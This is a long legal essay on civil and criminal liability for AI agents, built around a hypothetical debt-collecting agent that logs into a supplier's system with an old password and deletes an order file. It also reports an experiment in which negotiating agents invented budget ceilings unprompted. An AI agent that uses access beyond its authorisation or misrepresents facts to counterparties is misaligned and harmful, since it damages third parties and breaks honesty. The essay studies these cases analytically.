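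This approach fits the evidence better than a single rule for all AI. The importer's case falls between the categories, because the loss is financial but doesn't come from a market crash. An insurer could probably cover occasional deletions by debt-collecting agents, but probably not thousands caused by one faulty update on the same day.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to create federal product liability for AI. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as "Introduced" in late August 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

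Under the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, every AI system would count as a product. Developers would be liable for failing to take reasonable care over design or warnings, and for breaking express promises about the product. They would also be strictly liable for harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if they had taken all possible care. The bill doesn't define that phrase, so judges could read it as imposing real strict liability or as another version of the risk-utility test.

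The bill solves some of the problems with existing product law. It defines design to include training, testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that it never designed the agent to use old passwords. It also covers financial injury, which would avoid the dispute over whether the order file is property. However, the section on who may sue lists individuals and government lawyers but not companies. If the supplier is a company, it might have no claim of its own, although the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer".

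The importer would count as a deployer, because the bill uses that term for anyone who uses an AI system for their own business. A deployer is normally liable only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, so using an agent as its developer intended would not normally make the importer liable. But if the developer were insolvent or outside the court's reach, the importer could be liable to the same extent as the developer. It could then claim the money back from the developer, but that right would be worth little if the developer were bankrupt.

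## Why criminal law usually demands more than negligence

A civil court that orders a careful importer to pay the supplier $40,000 is deciding who should bear a loss. A criminal court that convicted the same importer would also be condemning the importer as a wrongdoer, and might add a prison sentence. Most lawyers think this needs a stronger justification than compensation does. The usual argument for requiring mens rea has four premises:

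1. A criminal conviction condemns a person and may take away their liberty.
2. The state may do this only to people who deserve it.
3. People deserve it only if they chose to do wrong or to run an unjustified risk.
4. A merely negligent person made no such choice.

If all four premises are true, the state should never punish negligence, and strict criminal liability is even worse. Yet England and the United States punish some people for gross carelessness, and others without proof of any fault. Either those punishments are unjust or at least one premise is too strong.

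### Condemnation, desert and Wootton's alternative

Convictions for serious crimes condemn people, but a $50 fine for a small regulatory offence costs much less than a $40,000 civil judgment and may do little harm to anyone's reputation. The argument that criminal law should demand more than negligence because punishment is grave therefore gets weaker as the punishment gets lighter.

Barbara Wootton, a British social scientist and magistrate, rejected the claim that punishment must be deserved. Matravers and Cocoru, in *Revisiting the Hart/Wootton debate on responsibility*, explain that she saw criminal justice as a social policy for preventing harm. Since a death is the same harm whether it results from incompetent driving or a stabbing, a trial should establish only whether the defendant did the prohibited act. The judge would consider the defendant's state of mind afterwards, when deciding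 how to prevent a repetition. Under this scheme, a court would convict the importer once the prosecutor had proved a prohibited act, such as the deletion. The judge might then do nothing to an importer who had since turned on the approval setting, and impose strict conditions on one who had not.

Wootton also doubted that courts can tell who is responsible for their actions. In *R v Byrne*, a man had killed a young woman and mutilated her body. He relied on diminished responsibility, which reduces murder to manslaughter, and the horror of the killing was part of the evidence that he could not control himself. A medical witness accepted that, on this approach, the more depraved the act, the kinder the name for it. The appeal judges admitted that science could not distinguish an impulse he did not resist from one he could not resist, and left the question to the jury's common sense. This problem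 is serious for defences based on mental disorder but much less so for ordinary questions of knowledge, since an email may show that the importer knew about the old password.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart agreed with Wootton that criminal law exists to reduce harmful conduct, but argued that fairness allows the state to punish only people who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. This limit protects individual freedom by letting people largely control whether they are punished. Most people can be confident that they won't decide to commit a burglary next year, whereas anyone might cause an accident.

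Suppose a careful business runs 1,000 agent tasks a year, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying someone's data. If every such loss were a crime, the business would have nearly a 10% chance of committing a crime each year, and could avoid that risk only by no longer using the agent.

Hart also pointed out that some crimes, such as attempts, can't be defined without a state of mind. Someone who types the wrong password by mistake may press the same keys as someone trying to break in. Wootton wanted to prevent crimes, presumably including attempted ones, so she would have had to either keep a mental element in the definition of an attempt or treat both people as offenders.

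Hart and Wootton also disagreed about deterrence. Hart thought the law would deter less if a conviction no longer carried a stigma, which Wootton considered naive. Matravers and Cocoru regard that as an unresolved empirical question. Hart's argument about prediction and choice is stronger than Wootton's, but it applies mainly to strict liability. A person of ordinary ability can usually avoid gross carelessness, so being punished for it need not be unexpected.

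### Punishing someone for a risk they never noticed

Hart thought people can deserve punishment for harm they did not consciously choose. Someone who breaks a vase and says "I just didn't think" may fairly be told "But you should have thought." Greenberg, in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, explains that Hart's account depends on mental capacities, such as the ability to think before acting, to remember what needs doing, and to tell a dangerous situation from a harmless one. A person who has those capacities and a fair opportunity to use them could have taken care, just as a thief could have chosen not to steal. Hart would excuse a person who may have been unable to do better because their memory is defective or repeated instruction has never helped. His view is more lenient than the civil standard in *Vaughan v. Menlove*, under which limited intelligence was no excuse. Hart claimed only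 that punishing negligence can be fair, and left open whether legislators should do it.

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, two American criminal law theorists, reject even this. In *Negligence* (2009), a chapter of their book *Crime and Culpability*, they argue that failing to notice a risk is not culpable even if the person had a fair chance to notice it. In their hardest example, a couple named Sam and Ruth are giving a dinner party. They put their small child in the bath, leave the water running and go down to greet their guests, knowing they must soon go back and rightly believing they have plenty of time. But they become absorbed in making a good impression and forget, and the child dies.

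Most people would blame Sam and Ruth. Alexander and Ferzan reply that once Sam and Ruth had forgotten the child, nothing in their thoughts gave them a reason to go upstairs, and they could not decide to remember. On this view, people are culpable only for what they control, and they no longer controlled whether they noticed the danger.

One answer is that the parents were already at fault when they left the bathroom. Williams (2019), in *Taking Responsibility for Negligence and Non-negligence*, argues that leaving the child was unjustifiable because distraction was an obvious risk. If the parents saw that risk, they were probably reckless, but if they didn't, this answer only moves the negligence to an earlier moment.

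A more direct reply is that control doesn't require conscious awareness. In Williams's example, a fluent speaker controls what they say without deliberating over each word. A careful driver checks the mirror out of habit. Williams also points out that the argument from control may also excuse people who act knowingly. Someone who gives in to temptation shows little self-control, and Alexander and Ferzan themselves accepted in later work that people don't control how the reasons for and against an act appear to them when they act. If lack of control over one's thoughts excuses the forgetful parent, it is hard to see why it doesn't also excuse the reckless one.

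The line between noticing and not noticing is also blurred. Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, a 2010 review of the book, compares two drivers. One runs a red light with a vague feeling that this is dangerous. Alexander and Ferzan count that driver as reckless, because the details of the danger are just below conscious awareness. The other looks away from the road to change a CD and doesn't think about the danger, although a moment's thought would have revealed it. Simons asks why such an easily avoided failure isn't culpable too.

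Alexander and Ferzan also object that the "reasonable person" is arbitrary. If the reasonable person knows every relevant fact, negligence becomes strict liability, and if the reasonable person has exactly the defendant's beliefs, nobody who overlooks a risk can ever be negligent. Simons thinks it is sensible to define the reasonable person as someone in between, who starts with the defendant's beliefs but has the perception, reasoning and self-control that the community can fairly expect. The importer's jury, for example, would start with what the importer knew about the agent's earlier break-in and ask what a person with ordinary attention would have concluded from it. This test is imprecise, but so is the test of whether a known risk was "substantial".

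Greenberg raises a better objection to Hart, drawing on the work of the criminal law scholar Andrew Simester. Someone's ability to take care doesn't show that their failure to do so reflects badly on them. Two hospital managers might each forget to arrange a check on a surgical list, one because he was choosing his holiday and the other because she was dealing with a fire. Both had the capacity to remember, but only his lapse suggests that he cared too little about the patients. Greenberg would therefore require both an unused capacity to take care and a lack of proper concern for others.

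A criminal court should probably require more than an ordinary lapse, because careful, considerate people often make small mistakes, so a small mistake is poor evidence of indifference. A gross failure is better evidence, though not conclusive. The argument from desert therefore supports a strong preference for mens rea and a high threshold for criminal negligence, but not a complete ban on punishing people for risks they overlooked. Scholars still disagree. Finkelstein, in *Responsibility for Unintended Consequences*, opposes criminal negligence but acknowledges that the prevailing view since Hart has favoured it.

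### Deterrence, warning and prosecutors

Practical arguments mostly support the same conclusion. The threat of prison can influence someone who is weighing a risk, but not someone who hasn't yet noticed it. The threat can still work earlier, by prompting a manager to set up a checklist or a driver to put the phone away. But civil damages already give people a reason to take these precautions, and adding the threat of prison may lead them to overspend on them or give up useful activities altogether.

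Requiring a mental element also gives people warning. Someone who knows the relevant facts at least has a reason to find out whether the law forbids what they are doing. An importer who knows that the agent is about to enter the supplier's system without permission can stop and ask a lawyer, but one who doesn't know has no reason to ask.

Mens rea limits prosecutors as well. If a crime needs no guilty mind, many harmless people may be technically guilty, and the prosecutor's choice of whom to charge matters more than the trial. Prosecutors have a reason to want such offences, because they are easier to prove. In an English case of 1846, about a tobacco dealer who didn't know that his stock was adulterated, Baron Parke defended strict liability by saying that officers would very seldom be able to prove knowledge. But many serious crimes are difficult to prove, and courts don't usually respond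 by dropping the requirement that causes the difficulty.

### How courts presume a guilty mind

Legislators often define a crime without mentioning a state of mind. American and English judges then presume that the legislature meant to require one. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Morissette, a scrap collector, went deer hunting on an Air Force bombing range in Michigan. He shot no deer, so he loaded three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings onto his truck in broad daylight and sold them for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge told the jurors that this was no defence, and they convicted him of knowingly converting government property.

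The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Jackson wrote that the link between punishment and a mental element is almost as instinctive as a child's "But I didn't mean to". Theft had always required a guilty mind, so Congress could not remove that requirement just by leaving it out of the statute. Morissette knew he was taking the casings, but the jury should have decided whether he knew they still belonged to someone.

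The Court extended the reasoning to a modern regulatory statute in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Police found a rifle in Staples's home that somebody had altered to fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun. Staples said it had never fired automatically while he owned it. The Court held that the government had to prove he knew it could fire that way. Owning an ordinary gun has long been lawful in the United States, so without this requirement the statute could make criminals of people who thought they were doing nothing unusual. The maximum penalty of ten years in prison also suggested that Congress had not meant to drop mens rea.

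Three later rulings show how far American judges will go to avoid convicting people for carelessness:

- In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), a man had posted violent lyrics about his estranged wife and others on Facebook. The jury convicted him of making threats after hearing that it was enough if a reasonable person would have foreseen how readers would take the posts. The Supreme Court reversed, because that is a negligence standard and the statute did not call for one. It left open whether recklessness would be enough.
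- In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), two doctors had received sentences of more than 20 years for prescribing opioids and other drugs improperly. The Court held that once a defendant produces evidence of being authorised to prescribe, the government must prove that the defendant knew the particular prescription was unauthorised, or intended it to be. The government had proposed asking whether the doctor made an objectively reasonable effort to prescribe properly, and the Court rejected this because it would make guilt depend on a hypothetical reasonable doctor.
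- In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man had sent hundreds of unwanted messages to a singer. The Court held that the constitutional protection of free speech requires at least recklessness about whether such messages would seem threatening.

*Ruan* is the closest to the importer's case, because authorisation determines whether prescribing a drug or logging in to a computer is lawful. *Counterman* rests on a constitutional rule, so a legislature cannot overcome it by writing a clearer statute, as it can with the presumption about what it meant in the other two cases.

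English judges apply a similar presumption. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), a teacher had let rooms in a farmhouse to tenants who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. Magistrates convicted her of being concerned in managing premises used for smoking cannabis. The House of Lords quashed the conviction, and Lord Reid said that courts must read a mental element into a statute that is silent about one, unless there is good reason to think Parliament meant otherwise.

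*B v DPP* (2000) strengthened the rule. A 15-year-old boy had asked a 13-year-old girl for a sex act, and said he believed she was over 14, the age limit in the statute. The Lords held that the prosecution had to prove that he did not honestly believe this, even if the belief was unreasonable. A statute could remove the mental element by implication only if the implication was "compellingly clear".

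Parliament can still remove the requirement of a guilty mind. In 2008 the House of Lords upheld a 15-year-old's conviction for raping a child under 13, although the prosecution accepted that he had thought the girl was 15. When Parliament rewrote the law on sexual offences in 2003, it made liability strict as to the age of victims under 13, so his belief was no defence. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, so strict criminal liability is not confined to minor offences.

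### Deaths, drugs and food

Gross negligence manslaughter, the offence in *Adomako*, also carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. English judges limit it partly by requiring a serious and obvious risk of death. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to properly examine the back of a boy's eyes, and he later died of a condition that the examination would probably have revealed. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the jury should have judged the risk from what she knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have shown. A careless failure to investigate may therefore not be manslaughter, even if it is serious enough to end a career.

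American judges have made their largest exception for what they call public welfare offences, which protect the public from things like impure food and dangerous drugs. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), the defendants had sold opium and cocaine products without the required order forms. The Supreme Court held that the government did not have to prove the defendants knew the narcotics law covered those products. It compared them to taxpayers, who have to find out the facts that determine their tax or risk punishment.

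Liability in *Balint* was not completely strict, because the sellers had to know they were selling drugs of some kind, as the Court later explained in *Staples*. Someone who knows that a thing is dangerous should expect it to be regulated and can look up the rules. Someone who ships acid while honestly believing it to be distilled water has no such warning. The Court applied this reasoning to hand grenades but not to ordinary guns.

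In *Morissette*, Justice Jackson gave three reasons for the exception. The penalties are usually small, a conviction does little damage to the defendant's reputation, and the defendant could normally have prevented the offence with reasonable care. These reasons don't fit every case. The maximum sentence in *Balint* was five years, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943).

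### Executives who didn't know

Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers, relabelled them and sold them on. Some of the shipments were adulterated or misbranded. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, without evidence that he had known about the shipments. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The Court reasoned that consumers can't test their own medicine, while someone in "responsible relation to a public danger" at least has an opportunity to find out what is wrong.

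The Court refused to define which employees have this responsible relation, and trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to be sensible about it. Justice Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that Congress should have given company officers an unmistakable warning. His criticism is fair, because trusting prosecutors to be sensible does little to help a packer who can't tell whether the law applies to him.

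The U.S. Supreme Court clarified the rule, now known as the responsible corporate officer doctrine, in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was the chief executive of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. The next year its inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse too. Park consulted Acme's vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. In March 1972 the inspectors found improvements, but they still found food contaminated by rodents.

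Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and said he didn't believe he could have done anything more constructive. But he admitted that largely the same people were responsible for cleanliness in Baltimore as in Philadelphia, and that the system "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Executives with the authority to prevent violations have a duty to look for them, correct them and set up systems to stop them. Delegating the job to apparently reliable people is not enough by itself. Executives have a defense if they show they were powerless to prevent the violation, since the law does not require the impossible.

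*Park* is often described as a strict liability case, but its facts look more like negligence, because the defendant had been warned and had relied on a system that had already failed. Still, the jurors had to find only that he had authority and responsibility over the situation, not that he was careless.

The penalties are not always small. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company that caused a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty as responsible officers, and the government had accepted that they did not know the eggs were contaminated. A $50 fine for an overlooked danger is easy to defend, but a three-month prison sentence needs something closer to proof of personal fault.

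### Canada's middle category

Canadian judges found a compromise in *R v City of Sault Ste Marie* (1978). The city had hired a company to dispose of its rubbish, and the waste polluted nearby water. The Supreme Court of Canada did not want to make the prosecutor prove that the city had known about the pollution, but it also thought it wrong to convict a defendant who had done everything reasonable to prevent it. It divided offences into three categories:

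| Category | What the prosecutor must prove | Can a careful defendant escape conviction? |
|---|---|---|
| Mens rea | The prohibited act and the required state of mind | Yes, if the state of mind is missing |
| Strict liability | The prohibited act | Yes, by proving that it took all reasonable care or made a reasonable mistake of fact |
| Absolute liability | The prohibited act | No |

Regulatory offences belong in the middle category unless the legislature clearly provides otherwise. Canadian lawyers call this category strict liability, although it is negligence with the burden of proof reversed. The defendant has to prove on the balance of probabilities that it exercised care, or "due diligence".

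Suppose a Canadian regulator prosecutes a company after its software agent releases waste into a river. The court acquits if the evidence makes it 60% likely that the company took all reasonable care, but convicts if the figure is 40%, despite a substantial chance that the company was careful. For an ordinary crime of negligence, the court would acquit in both cases, because the prosecutor would have to prove carelessness beyond reasonable doubt. Under absolute liability, it would convict in both.

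The obvious drawback of this approach is that courts can convict a defendant who may well have been careful. The argument for it is that the company holds the maintenance records, test results and agent logs, and can usually explain what it did far more easily than a prosecutor can reconstruct it. That argument is persuasive for a business facing a fine but much less so for an individual facing prison. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that absolute liability cannot be combined with imprisonment, in a case about a law that jailed people for driving while banned even if they did not know about the ban.

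The due diligence defence seems better than the American approach in *Park*, because a court has to consider what the defendant did. British legislators have also used it in specific statutes, including the Food Safety Act 1990.

### What makes an exception easier to justify

Low penalties, regulated trades and grave danger explain most of these exceptions, and each addresses a different part of the argument from desert. A small fine involves little condemnation and no loss of liberty. A person who enters a regulated trade has chosen to take on its duties and has notice that there are rules, even if they did not choose the particular violation. Where the danger is grave and obvious, a failure to notice it is better evidence of how much the person cared.

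No single feature justifies every exception. Gross negligence manslaughter carries heavy penalties, but it also requires a death, an obvious danger and a very bad failure. A grocer can be fined for a dirty warehouse that kills nobody, but the fine is small and the grocer chose the business. The exceptions are hardest to defend when the penalty is heavy and the prosecutor proves almost nothing about fault, as in the DeCosters' case.

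The importer's case has few of these features. Collecting debts with software is not like selling medicine, the lost file endangered nobody's life, and an importer who never thought about the old passwords had no particular warning. A legislature could still create an offence of negligence or strict liability for people who run software agents. The case for it would be strongest where the defendants were licensed operators of dangerous systems and the only penalty was a fine.

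### The 2025 order against strict criminal liability

American federal agencies can issue regulations that carry criminal penalties, and nobody knows exactly how many such crimes exist. *Executive Order 14294*, which President Trump signed on 9 May 2025, cited an estimate of hundreds of thousands, spread over more than 48,000 sections of regulations. The order declared criminal enforcement of regulations "disfavored", particularly for strict liability offences, and told agencies to consider civil or administrative enforcement instead.

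The order gave every agency a year to publish a list of its criminal regulations, with the penalty and required state of mind for each. New criminal regulations should specify a state of mind for every element, and a proposal for strict liability has to go through an additional White House review. Agencies also had to consider whether they could adopt a default state-of-mind requirement for regulations that don't mention one.

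An agency deciding whether to refer a case to prosecutors should consider the harm, the possible gain to the defendant, the defendant's expertise or licence, and any evidence that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The last factor goes further than *Morissette* or *Staples*, which required knowledge of the facts but not of the law. Considering expertise or a licence still leaves room for the idea behind public welfare offences, since a licensed specialist has less excuse for not knowing the rules.

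Agencies had 45 days to publish guidance on referrals, and several, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, did so in mid-2025. In *What the New Executive Order on "Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations" Means*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond predicted fewer but more severe environmental prosecutions, focused on intentional misconduct. A business that carelessly polluted a river would then be more likely to face a civil penalty than a criminal charge.

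The order does not apply to immigration enforcement, national security or defence. It also does not change Congress's statutes, including the food and drug law under which the government prosecuted Park. Defendants can't enforce the order in court, and a later president could revoke it.

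## Whether software itself could have a guilty mind

If the importer never imagined a break-in, they lack the state of mind that most serious crimes require. But the agent found the password, worked out where to use it and deleted the file. If a clerk had done the same, a jury would probably have little trouble finding intent. Some scholars have therefore asked whether software could have mens rea of its own.

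The usual answer is no. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, give a standard version of the argument. An AI system can carry out the outward part of a crime, such as getting into a protected computer, but a machine that isn't sentient can't have the guilty mind. Set out in steps:

1. Mens rea is a mental state.
2. Present software has no mental state that the law recognises.
3. Present software therefore cannot be guilty of a crime that requires mens rea.

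This argument doesn't cover strict liability offences, where the only bar to convicting software is that it isn't a legal person. The second premise is also partly about the law, so a legislature could make it false by recognising something inside software as a mental state. Whether software can have intentions is therefore a separate question from whether the law should attribute them to it, and neither question settles what punishing software would achieve.

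### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, not a description of someone's mental state. Courts convict companies, for example, even though companies have no minds. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the court enforced a signed agreement to sell a farm, although the seller said he had been joking, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. American statutes on electronic contracts let software make a binding agreement that no human reviews at the time, and the decision to deploy the software supplies the intent.

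These examples are more persuasive about contracts than about crimes. Contract law ignores private intentions because the other party relied on the intentions expressed outwardly. Criminal courts also infer intent from conduct, but they treat the conduct as evidence of a state of mind, which the defendant can rebut. Gervais and Nay cite *Morissette*, but the scrap collector in that case won because the jury had not decided what he actually believed. Except for companies, the first premise holds fairly well in criminal law.

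Gervais and Nay would let courts treat software's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, such as holding a firm to a contract, but they don't want to convict software. A person or company would remain responsible. Courts would consider five factors: how much initiative the system takes, whether it persists towards a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky the setting is. Initiative and persistence are at least evidence of purpose, but opacity isn't, because being unable to explain what an agent did doesn't make it more likely that the agent meant to do it. Opacity may be a good reason to make a developer pay when evidence is missing, but a court can do that without mentioning intent.

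### Two experiments on persistence and bargaining

Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intent. In the first, an agent had to build a working web service with a login system. Over 50 trials, the environment introduced faults at successive stages. The faults varied in order and severity, and included missing software, file-permission errors and corrupted settings.

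The agent never switched goals. When a command failed, it rarely just repeated it and usually tried another method, sometimes rewriting the work in a different programming language. The trials with the most faults had the highest completion rate, apparently because small repairs were useless and the agent had to start over with a new approach. When it gave up, it named the obstacle and didn't substitute an easier task.

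In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The buyer's agent had instructions to keep the cost low, keep the terms flexible and obtain the source code. The seller's agent had instructions to maximise revenue, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. Every negotiation ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted rounds, and the agents devised terms they had not been given. They also consistently misrepresented their positions without instructions to do so, for instance by inventing budget ceilings.

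Gervais and Nay accept that their controlled settings don't represent all AI systems and that the results don't establish consciousness or moral agency. They add that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. They present this as more evidence of autonomy, but it is also a reason for caution because the preliminary evaluation of the software was itself done by software. Observing no change of goal in fifty trials is also statistically compatible with a true rate of goal changes of up to about 6%.

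A larger difficulty is that persistence shows only that the agent pursued the goal it had been given. The importer's agent persisted too, but its goal was a lawful refund. A prosecutor would need to prove a state of mind about the unauthorised login or the deletion, but the obstacles in the first experiment were ordinary technical faults.

The negotiations are closer to the legal problem, because an invented budget ceiling looks like a lie. But a liar knows that the statement is false, and the experiment doesn't seem to have tested whether the agents kept track of what was true. A high opening offer, which Gervais and Nay also count as misrepresentation, doesn't have to be false. The results are better evidence of what people should expect when they deploy such agents than of what the agents knew.

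### Testing what the agent was trying to do

Computer scientists have proposed more exact tests of intention. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their act not affected it.

Suppose an agent gives each possible state of the world a score and chooses the action with the highest expected score. It takes action *a* when it could have taken action *b*. It intends to affect outcome *O* if

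expected score of *a* ≤ expected score of *b*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have left it.

In other words, once *O* is guaranteed, the agent has no remaining reason to prefer *a*. When several outcomes matter together, the test uses the smallest set for which this is true, so that irrelevant outcomes don't count as intended. The agent then intends the best result it thought possible. If a patient dies in a risky operation, the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

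Suppose the importer's agent gives 10 points to recovering the refund and none to the order file. It subtracts 1 point for the effort of logging in, so logging in, deleting the file and getting the refund scores 9. Sending another reminder takes no effort but won't work, so it scores 0. The table shows what the reminder would score if a given outcome were guaranteed. A score of 9 or more means the agent intended that outcome.

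| Outcome guaranteed while the agent only sends a reminder | If the deletion is a by-product of the search | If deleting the file releases the refund |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| The refund arrives | 10 | 10 |
| The order file is gone | 0 | 10 |

In both versions the agent intended to get the refund. It intended the deletion only in the version where the supplier's system won't pay a refund until the order file is gone, because there the deletion is a means to the refund. Lawyers likewise treat a person who does one thing in order to achieve another as intending both.

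However, the answer depends on how someone describes the case. A defence lawyer could divide the deletion into two events, removing the file from the list of open orders and destroying the supplier's data. Only the removal releases the refund, so on this description the agent did not intend the destruction. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same difficulty in a version of the trolley problem where a man's body stops a runaway trolley before it kills five people. The person who diverted the trolley intended only to hit the man if the hit and the death are separate events in the model, but intended the death if they are one event. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about which model is right.

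It is also unclear where the scores would come from, since an agent built on a language model doesn't normally contain a list of them. An investigator could instead run copies of the agent in a replica of the supplier's system, which isn't possible with a human defendant. If the copies deleted the file in 90 of 100 runs when the file blocked the refund, and in 3 of 100 when it didn't, that would be good evidence that the deletion was a means to the refund.

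*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) points out that an investigator can inspect an algorithm's estimates of what would happen, if it made any, but cannot inspect a person's mind in the same way. The trial judge in *R v Moloney*, an English murder case, told the jurors that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside. Some learning systems, however, choose successful actions without explicitly predicting their results, so they may have no such estimates to inspect.

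Ashton's own test for direct intent requires that the algorithm had an alternative, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. But Ashton also counts the algorithm as aiming at the result if it expected some alternative to be less likely to cause that result. Taken literally, this would make the deletion directly intended even if it was a by-product the agent merely foresaw as possible, because the alternative, a reminder, would not have endangered the file. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test is closer to what lawyers mean by purpose.

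A side effect can still count as intended under the virtual-certainty test in *Woollin*, which lawyers call oblique intent. Ashton thinks algorithms are more likely to do criminal things as side effects than as aims. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach to cover such side effects. The adapted account depends on how likely the side effect is if the plan succeeds. Suppose the agent gave the old password a 30% chance of working, but predicted that if it did, the search would almost certainly destroy the file. The deletion would then be obliquely intended, even though it was unlikely when the agent began.

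One objection to these tests is that they are too easy to pass. A thermostat switches on the boiler only when the room is cold, so it would pass a crude version of the counterfactual test for intending to warm the room. Ashton avoids this by first requiring an agent to have certain capacities, including a causal model with which it predicts the results of its actions. A thermostat has no such model, but current software agents plausibly have something like one. It therefore seems reasonable to say that some software has intentions in this limited, functional sense.

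Having an aim is still well short of having a guilty mind. A chess program can intend to take a queen without being a fit subject for praise or blame. The importer's agent would have logged in just as readily with the supplier's permission, so no test of its aims can show that it knew it lacked permission. An investigator would need separate evidence of that, such as a note in its records that the account belonged to someone else. Even an agent that registered the lack of permission may not have understood why it mattered.

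### Doing without the software's intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the opposite position to Gervais and Nay, that AI programs, at least present ones, don't have intentions as humans do. If liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using AI. Ayres and Balkin would therefore hold the people and companies behind the software to objective standards. A court might presume that they intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability.

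Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. An American public figure who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A language model that invents a crime and attributes it to a senator has no malice. They argue that the rule exists to stop people from being frightened out of public debate, and that a program can't be frightened. They would treat the model like a defective product and ask what its makers could have done, such as installing filters. In copyright, they would give a fair use defence to a company that had taken enough steps to reduce infringement, so courts would not have to examine each output.

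For civil claims, this is simpler than finding intent in software, and it makes the same people pay. But the companies behind a program can fear lawsuits even if the program can't, and a developer might respond by making its model refuse to discuss politicians at all. The approach fits criminal law less well, because a presumption that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their acts is close to the rule in *Smith* that Parliament abolished. Such a presumption would let a jury convict the importer of an intentional crime for failing to think about old passwords.

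Mukherjee and Chang instead use facts about the software to find evidence of human fault. Their method, "operational agency", has an observable proxy for each kind of fault. They call it a "permeable legal fiction" because a court would look through the software to the people who shaped it.

| Fault in a person | Proxy in the software | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Goal-directedness | The reward used in training, or goals built into the training examples |
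| Foresight | Predictive processing | Risk scores, logged warnings and what the training data contained |
| Lack of reasonable care | Safety architecture | Weak filters, no human approval step, or no attempt to break the safeguards before release |

In one example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates other AI agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. If the developer had rewarded the system for getting around copyright protection, that would be direct evidence of the developer's intent. A broad goal such as maximising engagement at all costs might suggest recklessness or negligence if it foreseeably led to harm.

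Goal-directedness is evidence of the developer's intent only when someone built the harmful aim into the system. The importer's agent was presumably trained to complete its users' tasks, which is little evidence that the developer wanted break-ins. If the agent logged a warning that a login might be unauthorised and nobody read it, the warning could help to show that someone should have known, but not that anyone did know, as recklessness requires. Training data is even weaker evidence of foresight, because a model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every kind of harm. If that counted as the developer's foresight, almost every harm would be foreseeable. Safety architecture is the most useful proxy, and assessing it means returning to the Hand formula.

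In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued that the law should give AI agents duties of their own without treating them as guilty or as persons. They also argued that developers should design the agents to refuse to act illegally, even when a user orders them to. A court could then say that the importer's agent had broken a legal duty, and the people who built or deployed it could face consequences.

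This would remove the odd result that the same login is unlawful for a clerk but not for the software that replaces the clerk. But many legal duties refer to states of mind. For example, it is unclear how an agent should follow a rule against knowingly entering a system without permission until someone decides what counts as knowledge in software. The proposal therefore still needs functional tests like the ones above, though not to prove blame.

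### Convicting the software

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli law professor, is the most prominent defender of criminal liability for software. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) sets out three models, two of which put the guilt on humans and so do not require software to have a mind. Under "perpetration-via-another", a person uses the software to commit a crime, as they might use a small child, and only the person is guilty. Under "natural-probable-consequence" liability, the programmer or user is guilty when the software commits an offence that they did not plan but that was a natural and probable result of their actions.

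Under "direct liability", the AI system itself is the offender. Abbott and Sarch's *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes Hallevy's argument that if an AI entity meets every element of an offence, "both external and internal", nothing should prevent its conviction. This assumes that software can meet the internal elements, which the standard argument denies. A system that passes Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test has something that works like purpose, but legislators who wrote "knowingly" or "intentionally" into older statutes were thinking of people. A court would still have to decide whether the offence requires purpose itself or only something that works like it.

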